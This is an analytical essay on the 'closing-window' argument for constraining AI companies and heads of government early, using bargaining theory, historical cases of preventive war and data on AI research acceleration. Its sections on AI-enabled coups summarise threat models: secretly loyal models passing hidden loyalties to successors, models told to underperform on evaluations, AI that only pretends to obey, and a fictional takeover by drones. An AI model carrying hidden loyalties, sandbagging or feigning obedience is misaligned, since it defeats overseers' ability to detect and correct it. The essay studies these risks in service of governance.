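# The Closing-Window Argument for Constraining AI-Empowered Actors Early

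## The argument and its premises

The closing-window argument is that limits on people and institutions that command very capable AI have to come early, while someone can still insist on them. A few of these actors, such as the head of an AI company or a president, may soon have AI that does whatever they ask and far outperforms anything available to others. As that advantage grows, the courts, legislatures and regulators that now check them will lose the means to do so. Writers on AI-enabled coups, presidential power and the regulation of AI companies have made versions of this argument, though they seldom state every step.

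### A company and its legislature

A company that builds AI might have its own AI do most of its work: designing the next model, running the data centres, managing the money and drafting replies to regulators. The chief executive would give the instructions while a handful of people watched. The legislature of the country where the company operates would have several hundred members, some thousands of staff, and whatever AI it could buy.

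The chief executive is a *principal*, a person or institution whose instructions an AI system carries out. The legislature is an *overseer*, a body whose task is to limit a principal. Courts, regulators, boards, electorates and foreign states can also be overseers. The AI is *obedient* if it reliably does what its principal wants, whether or not that serves anyone else.

*Leverage* is whatever an overseer can credibly threaten or withhold to make a principal accept a limit. The legislature has a good deal of leverage today, since it can cancel the company's government contracts, make its managers criminally liable, or order its data centres to close. A threat to close the data centres loses most of its credibility once hospitals and tax offices depend on them.

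*Enforcement capacity* is more practical: the ability to detect a breach, decide on a response, impose it and withstand retaliation. Suppose a statute forbids the company to train a model above a certain size without a permit, and the company trains one anyway. The regulator has to find out, which was easier when hundreds of engineers knew and any of them could report it. The legislature has to agree on a response while the company uses its AI to produce lawsuits, briefings and advertisements against it. Officers have to enter the building or freeze the accounts. The country then has to withstand the effects if the company withdraws its services or does something worse. A failure at any of these points is enough to defeat the limit. The most extreme form of enforcement is a *showdown*, in which an overseer uses its full powers against a principal, such as a shutdown order, a prosecution or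 a seizure. If both sides expect the overseer to lose a showdown, it has little bargaining power even when no showdown takes place.

The *capability gap* is the difference between what a principal can do with its AI and what its overseers can do with theirs. Even a modest improvement in a company's AI can create a gap if the company keeps it to itself, but there is no gap if the legislature's auditors have the same system, however advanced it is.

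No company fits this picture yet, but the leading ones are moving towards it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI. According to International Business Times' *Claude Is Helping Build Its Own Successor* (2026), AI leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development, and about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI's agents finish, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but they fail 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models. The subtitle of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), *The jagged frontier*, refers to this unevenness. The chief executives of both firms therefore still rely on many people who can refuse, resign or talk to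 a reporter.

### Why obedient AI is no remedy

Much research on AI safety aims at *alignment*, meaning AI that pursues the goals people intend it to have. Even if that research succeeded completely, and the company's AI never deceived or defied its chief executive, the legislature would still have to fear what the chief executive might do with a workforce that never refuses. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents a dilemma about artificial general intelligence powerful enough to dominate humanity. If it is misaligned, it may take over, and if it is aligned, it gives the people who control it more power than anyone can plausibly be trusted with. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan said of a president with loyal military robots that the technology required is "just alignment". Davidson, a researcher on AI strategy, replied that the president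 need only believe the robots are aligned. AI that was only pretending to obey could still carry out a coup, and the president would lose control afterwards. The argument therefore requires only that the AI obey for long enough. AI built to put the law before its principal could avoid the problem, but somebody would have to make the company build it that way, which is itself a constraint of the kind at issue.

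### The steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. Principals with obedient AI gain power faster than their overseers do.
2. Overseers therefore lose the capacity to enforce limits on them.
3. The loss is irreversible: overseers cannot regain their leverage within the time that matters, or can do so only at a prohibitive cost.

So only *early constraints*, limits that overseers put in place while they still have leverage, can bind.

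Step 1 compares rates of growth, so a legislature may get better AI every year and still fall behind. Step 2 does not follow from step 1 alone, because a wide gap disables an overseer only if enforcement depends on the abilities in which the overseer lags. A tax office with paper files can collect from a firm with computers as long as police and courts enforce its demands. The argument also needs the premise that AI will take over what enforcement depends on: information from insiders, the willingness of officials and soldiers to refuse an order, and ultimately force.

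Step 3 makes timing decisive. If overseers could recover lost leverage with reasonable effort, they could wait, watch what principals did with their AI, and act on evidence. Overseers also cannot rely on a principal's promise to submit to limits later, because of a *commitment problem*, in which a bargain fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot credibly promise not to.

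The three steps, if true, don't by themselves give anyone a reason to act. "Only early constraints can bind" could be true even if no constraint binds, early or late. Anyone who recommends early constraints is relying on two more premises, which usually go unstated.

4. Overseers have enough leverage and knowledge now to impose limits worth having.
5. Early constraints outlast the leverage that produced them. (This is the *persistence premise*.)

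Leverage in premise 4 is separate from will. A legislature may be able to bind a company but never do so, in which case the premise is true and the window still closes. Knowledge is harder to get. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. This dilemma threatens any plan to legislate first and learn afterwards.

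The persistence premise is in tension with step 2. If the legislature caps the company's training runs this year and the company ignores the cap five years from now, whatever would then prevent the legislature from imposing a new cap would also seem to prevent it from enforcing the old one. An early constraint can therefore survive only if something other than the overseer's later strength sustains it. The constraint might keep the capability gap from opening, engineers might build it into the AI itself, or it might give other powerful parties a reason to defend it. A statute alone does none of these things. In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher makes this point about the executive branch, arguing that with superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) it will be too strong to control unless oversight and enforcement improve along with the laws.

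### A strong and a weak conclusion

People who speak of a closing window may be drawing a strong conclusion, that only early constraints can bind, or a weak one, that early constraints are easier to impose or more likely to bind than late ones.

A little notation shows how far apart these are. Let *e* be the chance that an overseer who tries to impose a limit early succeeds, *s* the chance that the limit then still binds after power has shifted, and *l* the chance that an overseer who waits until after the shift gets a binding limit. On the strong conclusion *l* is zero, or near enough, and *e* × *s* is above zero. On the weak conclusion *e* × *s* is merely greater than *l*. (The same comparison works for costs.)

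Suppose, with invented figures, that an early attempt has a 60% chance of success and a late one 25%, so the window is closing. If only 30% of early limits survive the shift, an early attempt produces a lasting limit 18% of the time, and waiting does better. If half survive, the figure is 30%, and acting early does better. But an overseer can try early and then try again later, so poor survival is a reason not to act early mainly when acting early has drawbacks of its own.

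The strong conclusion follows only if steps 1 to 3 hold in their strongest form, so that every overseer's enforcement capacity falls below what any worthwhile limit requires and stays there. A single exception would refute it, such as a foreign state that keeps pace or a court whose orders a dominant company still obeys because its customers expect it to. The weak conclusion needs only that enforcement gets harder as the gap widens. The decline can be gradual, and enforcement capacity can partly recover later. However, the weak conclusion can require early constraints to be more durable. If late constraints are hopeless, any chance that an early one lasts counts in its favour, whereas if they are merely difficult, early constraints have to last well enough to work better than late ones.

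A legislature should also act differently depending on whether the strong or the weak conclusion is true. If the strong one is, a crude limit now may be better than a good one in three years. If the weak one is, the legislature has to weigh the leverage it would lose by waiting against what it would learn.

### Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on coups

The fullest statement of the argument is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The report is about coups rather than the loss of oversight in general. It covers both overnight military takeovers and cases where a head of state removes the checks on the office over several years.

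They argue for something like step 1 based on how many AI workers there could be and who would command them. Even a dictator today depends on soldiers, officials and a workforce, which spreads power through society. The authors estimate that if AI systems become as efficient as the human brain by 2030, AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies, each working around the clock. Access to the best systems would also narrow, because fewer firms could pay for them and executives within each firm could demand unrestricted use while employees and the public waited. Companies already use new models internally for months before release. Once AI speeds up AI research, those months could give internal models an enormous lead in ability over public ones.

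For step 2, they describe what overseers would fail to see or stop. Auditors with weaker AI might not find a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition that makes a system serve one person while it appears to serve everybody. In one of their invented scenarios, a company automates its research and then its factories, and raises trillions of dollars. The government has the law on its side when it moves to break up the company as a monopoly, but it acts too late, and the chief executive has the robots build an army of tiny drones to neutralise key officials.

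A successful coup might be irreversible, because a ruler with AI soldiers and officials could stay in power indefinitely. The paper also describes a less visible kind of lock-in. A secretly loyal AI that helps to build its successors can pass its loyalty on through each generation until it reaches military systems. An army that inspects such systems carefully when it buys them may already have missed the chance to catch the loyalty, which came years earlier inside the company. This is the most convincing form of the closing-window argument, because the late check fails for a specific technical reason and not just because the checker has become weaker overall.

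Forethought concludes from this that protections must be in place "by the time AI systems can meaningfully assist with coups", so preparation must start now. The protections include rules for how AI systems should behave, independent audits, security that holds even against senior executives, and shared access to advanced AI. The deadline is a level of capability rather than a date, and overseers could fail to notice when AI systems reach it. A leader might instruct a model to do badly on tests, and when Forethought was writing, in April 2025, no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do.

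The report concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power, but it offers several replies. Some protections need more than one party's consent to undo. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, for example, and other powerful people would resist losing their share of information and control. Protections that barely reduce productivity would also leave a leader without a respectable excuse for scrapping them. Many leaders may be opportunists who would take power if the chance arose but would not work to dismantle a safeguard first. And nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, so even the powerful have reason to want protection from one another.

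The point about opportunists is the strongest of these because it doesn't depend on any safeguard withstanding a determined attack. But together the replies support only the weak conclusion, not the strong one. They are reasons to think early protections would improve the odds, and the authors claim that even marginal improvements would notably reduce the risk.

### Neighbouring claims, and the complaint that law is slow

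Several writers use similar terms for different ideas. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks whether governments will remain able to restrain AI development as a whole. They might lose that ability through the spread of chips and cheaper training methods, even if no single principal grew strong. *Radical Optionality* proposes that governments prepare to regulate, so that they can respond to many possible futures, instead of deciding now whether to regulate.

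The most common related complaint is that law is slow. Amodei writes that in the several years Congress can need to act, AI can go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* has the argument's name in its title, but it also describes a mismatch between rapid change and rules that take years to make.

The closing-window argument differs from the claim that legislatures act too slowly. Suppose a legislature could pass an excellent law in an afternoon. If slowness were the whole problem, the law would bind the company whenever it was passed. According to the closing-window argument, the company could ignore even a quickly passed law once power had shifted. Slowness still matters, but only because a slower legislature has to start earlier. One that needs three years to act has to begin three years before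 it loses its leverage.

Amodei himself uses "window of opportunity" in yet another sense, to mean that clear evidence of danger and a public backlash have made policymakers unusually willing to act. Such attention can fade even while governments keep all their powers, and the next accident can revive it. Elsewhere in the same essay he comes much closer to the argument, warning that AI could suddenly confer enormous power while bypassing democratic oversight. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* of a "closing window" for durable safeguards before AI outpaces the institutions that govern it. "Outpaces" could mean that those institutions will be late or that they will be too weak, and only the second meaning fits the argument.

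### The company head and the head of government

The argument applies to both kinds of principal, but its premises do not hold equally well for each.

The head of an AI company starts out knowing what the company has built but has no force to command. The state can tax, prosecute or shut down the company, but it can't see what the company has built. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that trouble might start when an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to an unreleased system begin to use it for their own ends. In the AXRP interview, Davidson said that in practice there are few effective checks on AI chief executives. He also thought a company coup might prove technically impossible, because a modern army would run on hundreds of different AI systems, and contractors and security staff would be checking all of them for tampering. Overseers therefore have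 ample leverage over company heads today (premise 4), but it is uncertain whether a company could ever become too powerful for the state to control (steps 1 and 2).

Heads of government, by contrast, already command the police and the army, and the main constraint on them has been other people. In his lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that the real constraint on American presidents has always been practical. One person cannot supervise nearly three million employees, and officials who dislike an order can delay it, misread it or quietly let it drop. AI trained on a president's preferences could check every memo and recommendation against them. Rozenshtein thinks today's tools, or those of the next few years, are enough for this. Losing the check that soldiers provide would be more serious. Rulers have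 needed a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how automated armies and bureaucracies that follow a dictator's commands would end that need.

So a president could gain power relative to Congress without inventing anything, which makes steps 1 and 2 easier to believe but premise 4 harder. A president can veto limits on the office, interpret those that pass narrowly, and use secrecy rules to hide AI systems. Rozenshtein ends by asking whether Americans will constrain the artificial executive "while we still can", but on his own account this may already be hard.

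A dispute in 2026 showed that the two kinds of principal have leverage over each other. As Fried recounts in an essay for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions on using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Early in the year it asked for unrestricted use for any lawful military purpose. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, giving most of them six months to make the change. The government could not rewrite the terms by itself, as Forethought had argued, but it could stop using the supplier, and a contract with one supplier does not limit a president who can turn to another. If the model is open-source, there may be no supplier that can refuse. Rozenshtein notes that the Trump administration used Meta's Llama 2 to sort federal employees'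 replies to a mass email, and that Meta could not prevent it.

The two cases also interfere with each other, because the state that oversees the company is led by a president who could also abuse AI. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects security officials to move from questioning open-source models to questioning companies' paid services and data centres. Any measure that gives the state more control over the company may also give the president access to the company's AI. Nonzero's *Trump's Time-Release AI Power Grab* makes this complaint about the authority Trump has asserted over the release of language models, an authority that will make abuse easier for any president as the models improve. For this reason, Davidson preferred several competing, regulated companies to one central project, though he allowed that a carefully designed central project could still be safer than the present arrangement,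 which does little to restrain either the companies or the president.

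## Why a promise to accept limits later is not credible

The head of an AI company could offer to accept strict limits once its systems become dangerous if a legislature leaves the company alone while they are weak. This may sound fair, since the legislature would get the benefits of growth and avoid a fight. Even if the chief executive is sincere, the legislature couldn't count on the promise because of the commitment problem. The most careful accounts of this problem come from political scientists studying why states go to war and economists studying why ruling elites gave poor people the vote.

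### The peace a weaker state would have to accept

James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, points out that wars are puzzling because both sides would do better to agree beforehand on something like the settlement a war would produce and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. He finds two good explanations for why rational governments sometimes fail to do this. A government may hide or exaggerate its strength to get better terms, so that its opponent misjudges how strong it is. Or both governments may know everything that matters and still not settle, because one of them would later have a reason to break the agreement.

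Fearon uses broken agreements to explain preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one before the balance of power shifts. He thinks the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, whereas the usual explanation is that it expects to be attacked. A stronger rival can demand more, and the weakened state will give in rather than fight a war it would probably lose. The rival would gladly promise now not to use its future strength this way, since it doesn't want a war while it is still weak. But nobody can enforce that promise, so the declining state can't rely on it. This problem doesn't require bad faith. In Fearon's model, each government knows exactly what the other wants, and neither changes its mind.

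In 1914, for example, German and Austrian leaders feared the growth of the Russian army. Russia could in principle have promised not to push so hard in the Balkans that it endangered Austria-Hungary, which would have been better for everyone than a war. But a stronger Russia could have pushed anyway, and Austria-Hungary would have had to put up with it. Fearon thinks the deal was so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. He claims only that this problem made German leaders much more willing to risk a war, not that it caused the war by itself.

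In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Robert Powell (2006) shows that the same mechanism explains breakdowns in models of coups, civil wars and ordinary party politics. It operates when the parties cannot commit to a future division of what they are bargaining over, each can use some kind of power to lock in a share, using that power destroys part of the total, and the shares they could lock in change over time. According to Powell, parties might be unable to commit because there is no world government or no rule of law, or because one Congress cannot bind the next. The problem can therefore arise even where neither side has an army.

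### A two-period example

Suppose that control over a company's AI is worth 1 in each of two periods, and that the overseer and the principal can divide it however they like. In a showdown, each side loses 0.1 and the winner gets full control for all remaining periods. The overseer would win a showdown with probability 0.8 now, but only 0.2 later.

A showdown now is worth 1.5 to the overseer, which has an 80% chance of winning 2 and loses 0.1 whether or not it wins. It is worth 0.3 to the principal. Together they would get 1.8, but without a showdown they could share 2, so both would prefer some deals to a showdown.

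The principal can offer the overseer full control in the first period, which is worth 1. In the second period, the overseer would get only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from a showdown if it rejected the principal's terms, so the principal will have no reason to give it more. The offer is therefore worth 1.1 in total, and the overseer does better by having the showdown now. The principal could promise 0.6 in the second period, but both sides know that it would then give only 0.1.

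Now suppose a binding limit is available, one that holds in the second period however weak the overseer has become. If it gives the overseer 1 now and between 0.5 and 0.7 later, both sides do better than in a showdown. The table shows the case where the overseer gets 0.6 later.

| Outcome | Overseer | Principal |
|---|---|---|
| Showdown now | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Full control now and an unenforceable promise | 1.1 | 0.9 |
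| Full control now and a binding limit | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The principal would most prefer the outcome in the middle row, but it can't get it, because an overseer that sees what is coming will choose the showdown instead. The principal is therefore worse off because it can't bind itself. The example assumes the persistence premise, which is that a limit like the one in the last row can exist.

If the overseer's later chance of winning is 0.7 instead of 0.2, no binding limit is needed, because the overseer's future strength would keep the principal to the bargain. A later showdown would be worth 0.6 to the overseer, so the principal would have to give it at least that much. With full control in the first period, the overseer could get 1.6 in total, more than the 1.5 from a showdown now.

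More generally, let *p* be the overseer's chance of winning now and *r* its chance later. A showdown now is worth 2*p* − 0.1, and the best the overseer can get by waiting is 1 + *r* − 0.1. Talks therefore fail if

2*p* − 1 > *r*,

that is, if twice the present probability, minus one, exceeds the later probability. (This holds as long as *r* is at least 0.1. Below that, a later showdown isn't worth having.) With *p* at 0.8, talks fail if *r* is below 0.6. The cost of a showdown drops out because it hurts the overseer either way: it pays the cost if it fights now, and if it waits, the principal knows that fighting later would be costly and offers less.

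An overseer with only an even chance of winning today never meets this condition, however far its chances are about to fall. It accepts the best deal it can get now and later loses control without a confrontation. So talks risk breaking down mainly when the overseer is strong. A weak overseer can't rely on promises either, but it has no good alternative to accepting them.

These figures assume that the principal can dictate terms in the second period. Powell's test is more favourable to the bargain because it assumes only that the principal will never settle for less than it could get by fighting. In the original example, a later showdown would be worth 0.7 to the principal, so it could credibly leave the overseer as much as 0.3. That raises the offer to 1.3, which is still too little. Powell's general condition is that bargaining fails when the amount one side can secure by force rises by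 more than the two sides would save by not fighting. Here that amount rises by 0.4 for the principal, from 0.3 to 0.7, while avoiding a showdown saves only 0.2. By this test, bargaining is bound to fail if the overseer's later chance is below 0.4. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the outcome depends on how much the principal can demand later.

Whether talks fail depends on how fast the overseer's chance of winning falls. In an example with a third period, also worth 1, the chance falls from 0.8 to 0.55 overall, and a showdown at the start is worth 2.3 to the overseer. If the chance falls to 0.55 right after the first period, waiting is worth at most 2.0, so talks fail. If it falls to 0.75 first and reaches 0.55 only in the last period, waiting is worth up to 2.4, and the overseer has no reason to fight at any stage. The principal can make up for each step of a slow shift by giving the overseer more in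 the present, but in a fast shift the overseer loses more in one step than the principal can give.

### When the concession itself shifts the balance

In the example, the overseer grows weaker no matter what the two sides agree, but sometimes the agreement itself causes the weakening. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of its main reasons was that he might use them to press for more. The Winter War followed. A government deciding whether to let an AI company run its tax system faces a similar choice, because signing the contract would make the company harder to threaten later.

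Governments often won't fight over such concessions, as Fearon showed in later work that Powell describes. If each concession weakens the government only slightly, the rising side can make a series of demands, each small enough that giving in is no worse for the government than fighting. Only a concession that causes a sudden jump in power leads to war. In Powell's version, if fighting destroys a tenth of what is at stake, the jump must raise the rising side's chance of winning by at least 11 percentage points. A government could therefore hand over its tax system, then its benefits offices and then its courts' paperwork, without fighting ever looking worthwhile.

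### Votes instead of promises

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, use a commitment problem within countries to explain why nineteenth-century European elites gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them. In their model, a rich elite governs and a poor majority can threaten revolution only in some years. The elite can respond by taxing itself to fund handouts. But the poor know that the handouts will stop once the threat has passed, so if they expect few chances to revolt, they may prefer to do it while they can. Giving them the vote solves the problem because they can then set taxes in quiet years too. The elite loses more this way than through temporary handouts, but much less than in a revolution, in which it would lose everything.

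Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's reform bill in 1831, said, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." His bill followed years of riots, and the Reform Act of 1867, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million, came soon after the Hyde Park riots of 1866. Acemoglu and Robinson allow that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably also played a part, so the history is consistent with their theory but doesn't rule out other explanations. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background to that year's economics prize, lists their paper among those that helped explain how institutions change.

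An overseer whose strength is temporary should ask for power rather than promises of good behaviour. A company might promise to share its future profits with the public, but whether it does so depends on what it wants later. Giving a public body the right to inspect the company's models and veto their release would at least change what each side can do later, as granting the vote did, although this right too would be useless if the company could shut the inspectors out. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the elite cannot take the vote back once it has granted it, but they note that France disenfranchised 2.8 million men in 1850, a year after introducing universal male suffrage.

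In their model, the poor are also less likely to get the vote the more often they can threaten revolution. An elite that expects another threat soon has to keep redistributing income, so its promises to do so are believable. They think this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, got a welfare state without extending the vote, while Britain and France did extend it. An overseer could likewise rely on promises if it expects its leverage to return regularly, for instance because a company must keep renewing a licence it cannot do without, but promises are least credible when the overseer will not have leverage again.

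### Attacking first, stalling and hiding

The same calculation that favours early limits also favours early attack. If no binding limit is available, a strong but weakening overseer gets 1.5 from a showdown and 1.1 from waiting. A legislature that reasoned this way would close or seize the company this year for what it might be able to do in three years. It would do so even if the company had broken no law and, as in Fearon's account of war, even if its managers had good intentions.

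Powell also describes a route to the same conclusion that doesn't require a shift in power. If keeping a rival in check costs a great deal every year, fighting once to get rid of it may look cheaper. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. An overseer that had to pay for permanent, intensive monitoring of a powerful company might come to reason the same way.

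The principal, meanwhile, gains by stalling. In the example, a showdown now is worth 0.3 to it. If it can get through the first period, even by giving up all control during it, it will have 0.9 in the second. It can gain even more by concealing how weak the overseer will become. Suppose the overseer's later chance of winning is 0.2, but the principal persuades the overseer that it will be 0.7. The overseer will then expect 0.6 later and settle for 0.9 now. The overseer ends up with 1.0 in total instead of 1.5, and the principal gets the other 1.0.

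In *Causes of War*, the MIT political scientist Stephen Van Evera recounts how Hitler declared in May 1933, while Germany was still too weak to survive an attack, that his one great task was to secure peace in the world. Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, later remarked that France should have attacked then, and that Germany had got through "the danger zone" by keeping its opponents guessing. Such concealment also harms honest actors, because a company with nothing to hide will behave much like one that is waiting until it is strong enough to act.

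### How often states act on a closing window

Van Evera uses the term *window* for a period in which a state's relative strength is declining or about to decline. He argues that windows cause war in several ways besides preventive attack. For example, they make states rush or abandon negotiations and take more risks in diplomacy. By his count, nine major wars since 1756 have arguably stemmed from windows or from false perceptions of them. The historian A.J.P. Taylor went further and wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

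Such counts include only wars that happened, so they cannot show how often a state saw a window and did nothing. Levy gives some of the missing cases in *Preventive War*. Britain did not attack the United States when American power overtook its own in the late nineteenth century, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to stop them from getting nuclear weapons. The United States had a nuclear monopoly that was certain to end if it left the Soviet Union alone, and Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill both expressed the logic of using that monopoly. *Historical Trends on Preemption* attributes American restraint above all to a strong moral aversion to starting wars. Levy knows of no war for which the preventive motive alone was sufficient.

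Richard Ned Lebow, another political scientist, asked in *Windows of opportunity* (1984) whether states jump through them. His cases dealt more with states that had a favourable military balance than with states that feared an impending decline, so his study tests the temptation to exploit an advantage better than it tests Fearon's mechanism. Lebow has since assembled data on wars from 1648 onwards. In *The Past and Future of War*, he reports that rising, great and dominant powers have gone to war far more often for standing than for security or material gain. He finds no support in the data for rationalist theories of war, or for theories that attribute war to shifts in power. These findings are hard to reconcile with Taylor's claim, but fit more easily with Levy's more modest view that fear of decline often contributes to a decision for war without being enough to produce one.

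Levy also suggests why leaders might hold back. They face the political consequences of a war they start, but can leave the consequences of delay to their successors. A weakening state may also find allies, build up its own arms or hope that the shift will reverse. On the other hand, people tend to take greater risks to avoid losses than to make gains, which would make a desperate attack more attractive. Levy's example is Japan's attack on the United States in 1941.

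Even if states rarely go to war because a window is closing, the promises of rising powers are no more credible. A declining state that doesn't attack may get the worse peace that Fearon describes. For someone worried about AI companies, the more relevant outcome is this worse peace, in which the overseer waits and gets whatever the principal chooses to give it.

Van Evera judges that large windows are rare and that governments often imagine or exaggerate them. His lecture notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, describe them as "common in perception, rare in reality" and quote Bismarck's description of preventive war as committing suicide from fear of death. Governments have also made the opposite mistake. Levy reports that Britain appeased Germany in the 1930s largely because it expected Germany's gain in power to be temporary. A widespread feeling that time is running out is therefore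 poor evidence that it is, and the size and speed of any shift in power between AI principals and their overseers need to be measured separately.

### Regulators and companies are not states

Fearon compares states without a common authority to two gunslingers without a sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than fight, but neither can trust the other not to shoot him in the back. An AI company, however, is subject to the law. It can sign a contract that a court will enforce, put shares in a trust, or post a bond that it forfeits if it breaks its word. Its promise to accept limits in five years is as credible as the courts' ability to enforce it then. The commitment problem therefore arises for a company only if AI will put it beyond the reach of the law, which is step 2 of the closing-window argument. The problem explains why step 2 would matter but is not evidence that it is true.

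A legislature also doesn't need the company's agreement. States have to choose between war and a treaty that may not hold, whereas a legislature can impose a licensing law. Early action against a company can therefore be much milder than a preventive attack, and it usually has to be, because courts in a country with the rule of law will not let a government seize a firm merely because it will become powerful.

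The example also assumes that the winner of a showdown keeps control permanently. Most fights between regulators and companies end less decisively. A regulator that loses a case can bring a better one or ask for a new statute, and a company that loses pays a fine and carries on. When two parties expect to deal with each other many times, each has a reason to keep its promises. Fearon notes that the gunslingers lack this reason, since the loser may not be there for another round. If AI could make a single round decisive, repeated dealings would no longer protect a regulator either.

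Each side also includes people with different aims. Some legislators may have the company's data centres in their districts, and some of the company's employees may want stricter limits than the legislature does. In one of Powell's models, a country goes to war even though peace would leave it better off as a whole, because victory would improve the governing faction's chances of staying in power. A president might likewise confront an AI company, or avoid doing so, for reasons that have little to do with the balance of power between them.

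The overseer's promises are also weak. A company that accepts a moderate limit in exchange for no further limits has no guarantee that the next legislature will honour the deal. It might resist a tolerable limit because it expects more to follow, as the Finns did with their islands. In the two-period example, only the principal's promise is in doubt, so it understates how hard it may be to reach an early bargain with a company.

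The analogy works better where the overseer is a foreign state. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to countries racing to build superintelligence, and concludes that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one of them succeeds. No court could make the leading country keep a promise to share control afterwards. A head of government falls between a company and a foreign state. Courts and a legislature have formal authority over the office, but the officials who would have to carry out their orders against a president mostly work for the president.

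## Whether principals' power is outgrowing their overseers'

In the bargaining example, the outcome depended on how far and how fast the overseer's chance of winning a showdown would fall. The reason to expect it to fall is step 1 of the closing-window argument, that principals with obedient AI gain power faster than their overseers do. Figures about a company alone can't establish this, because a company whose AI improves tenfold in a year gains no power relative to a government whose AI improves just as much.

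### Where a lead would come from

The mechanism that could have the largest effect is AI that speeds up AI research. Better models help researchers build still better ones, and each cycle could be faster than the last. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, describes how the first developer to automate this work could pull far ahead. Competitors might start the same cycle, but if they started late enough, the leader might keep its advantage. Governments don't build the leading models, so they share in these gains only when a company lets them.

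Forethought stressed the advantage a company could gain by keeping its best models for internal use. The company loses sales by doing this, but the loss looks smaller the more those models contribute to its own research.

In a slower loop, revenue pays for computing power, which trains and runs more AI, which brings in more revenue. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year when he wrote in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the capital spending of the largest cloud-computing companies at four times its level when GPT-4 came out in 2023.

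The last mechanism, replacing people who might refuse, changes who holds power inside an organisation. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. A chief executive who could do without most of their employees would gain power even if the company gained none relative to the state.

### What a delay is worth

Suppose a company's AI capability doubles every six months and its overseer's doubles every twelve. Each year the company's capability quadruples while the overseer's doubles, so the ratio of the company's capability to the overseer's doubles every year.

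That example gives the overseer a slower growth rate of its own. More often, an overseer buys or downloads what companies have made, and gets it late. If it receives each of the company's models after three months, its capability grows exactly as fast as the company's. The company stays three months ahead, which is half a doubling, and the ratio stays at about 1.4. In general,

ratio = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time).

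If the doubling time falls to one month and the delay remains three months, the company is three doublings ahead, so the ratio is 8.

| Doubling time | Ratio with a three-month delay | Ratio with a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 |

A constant delay can produce a widening gap only while progress is getting faster. If the doubling time dropped suddenly from six months to one, the ratio would climb from 1.4 to 8 over the next three months and stay there. If progress later slowed to its old rate, the ratio would fall back to 1.4 within another three months. To keep the ratio at 1.4 throughout, an overseer would have to cut its delay from three months to about two weeks.

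Researchers measure AI capability by benchmark scores or by the length of the tasks a model can finish, but a model that is twice as good by either measure may be only slightly better at finding tax fraud. Computing power matters too, because an overseer with the same model as the principal it oversees but a hundredth of the computing power can run far fewer copies.

### How fast the leaders are improving

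The best evidence on whether doubling times are falling comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them.

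The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

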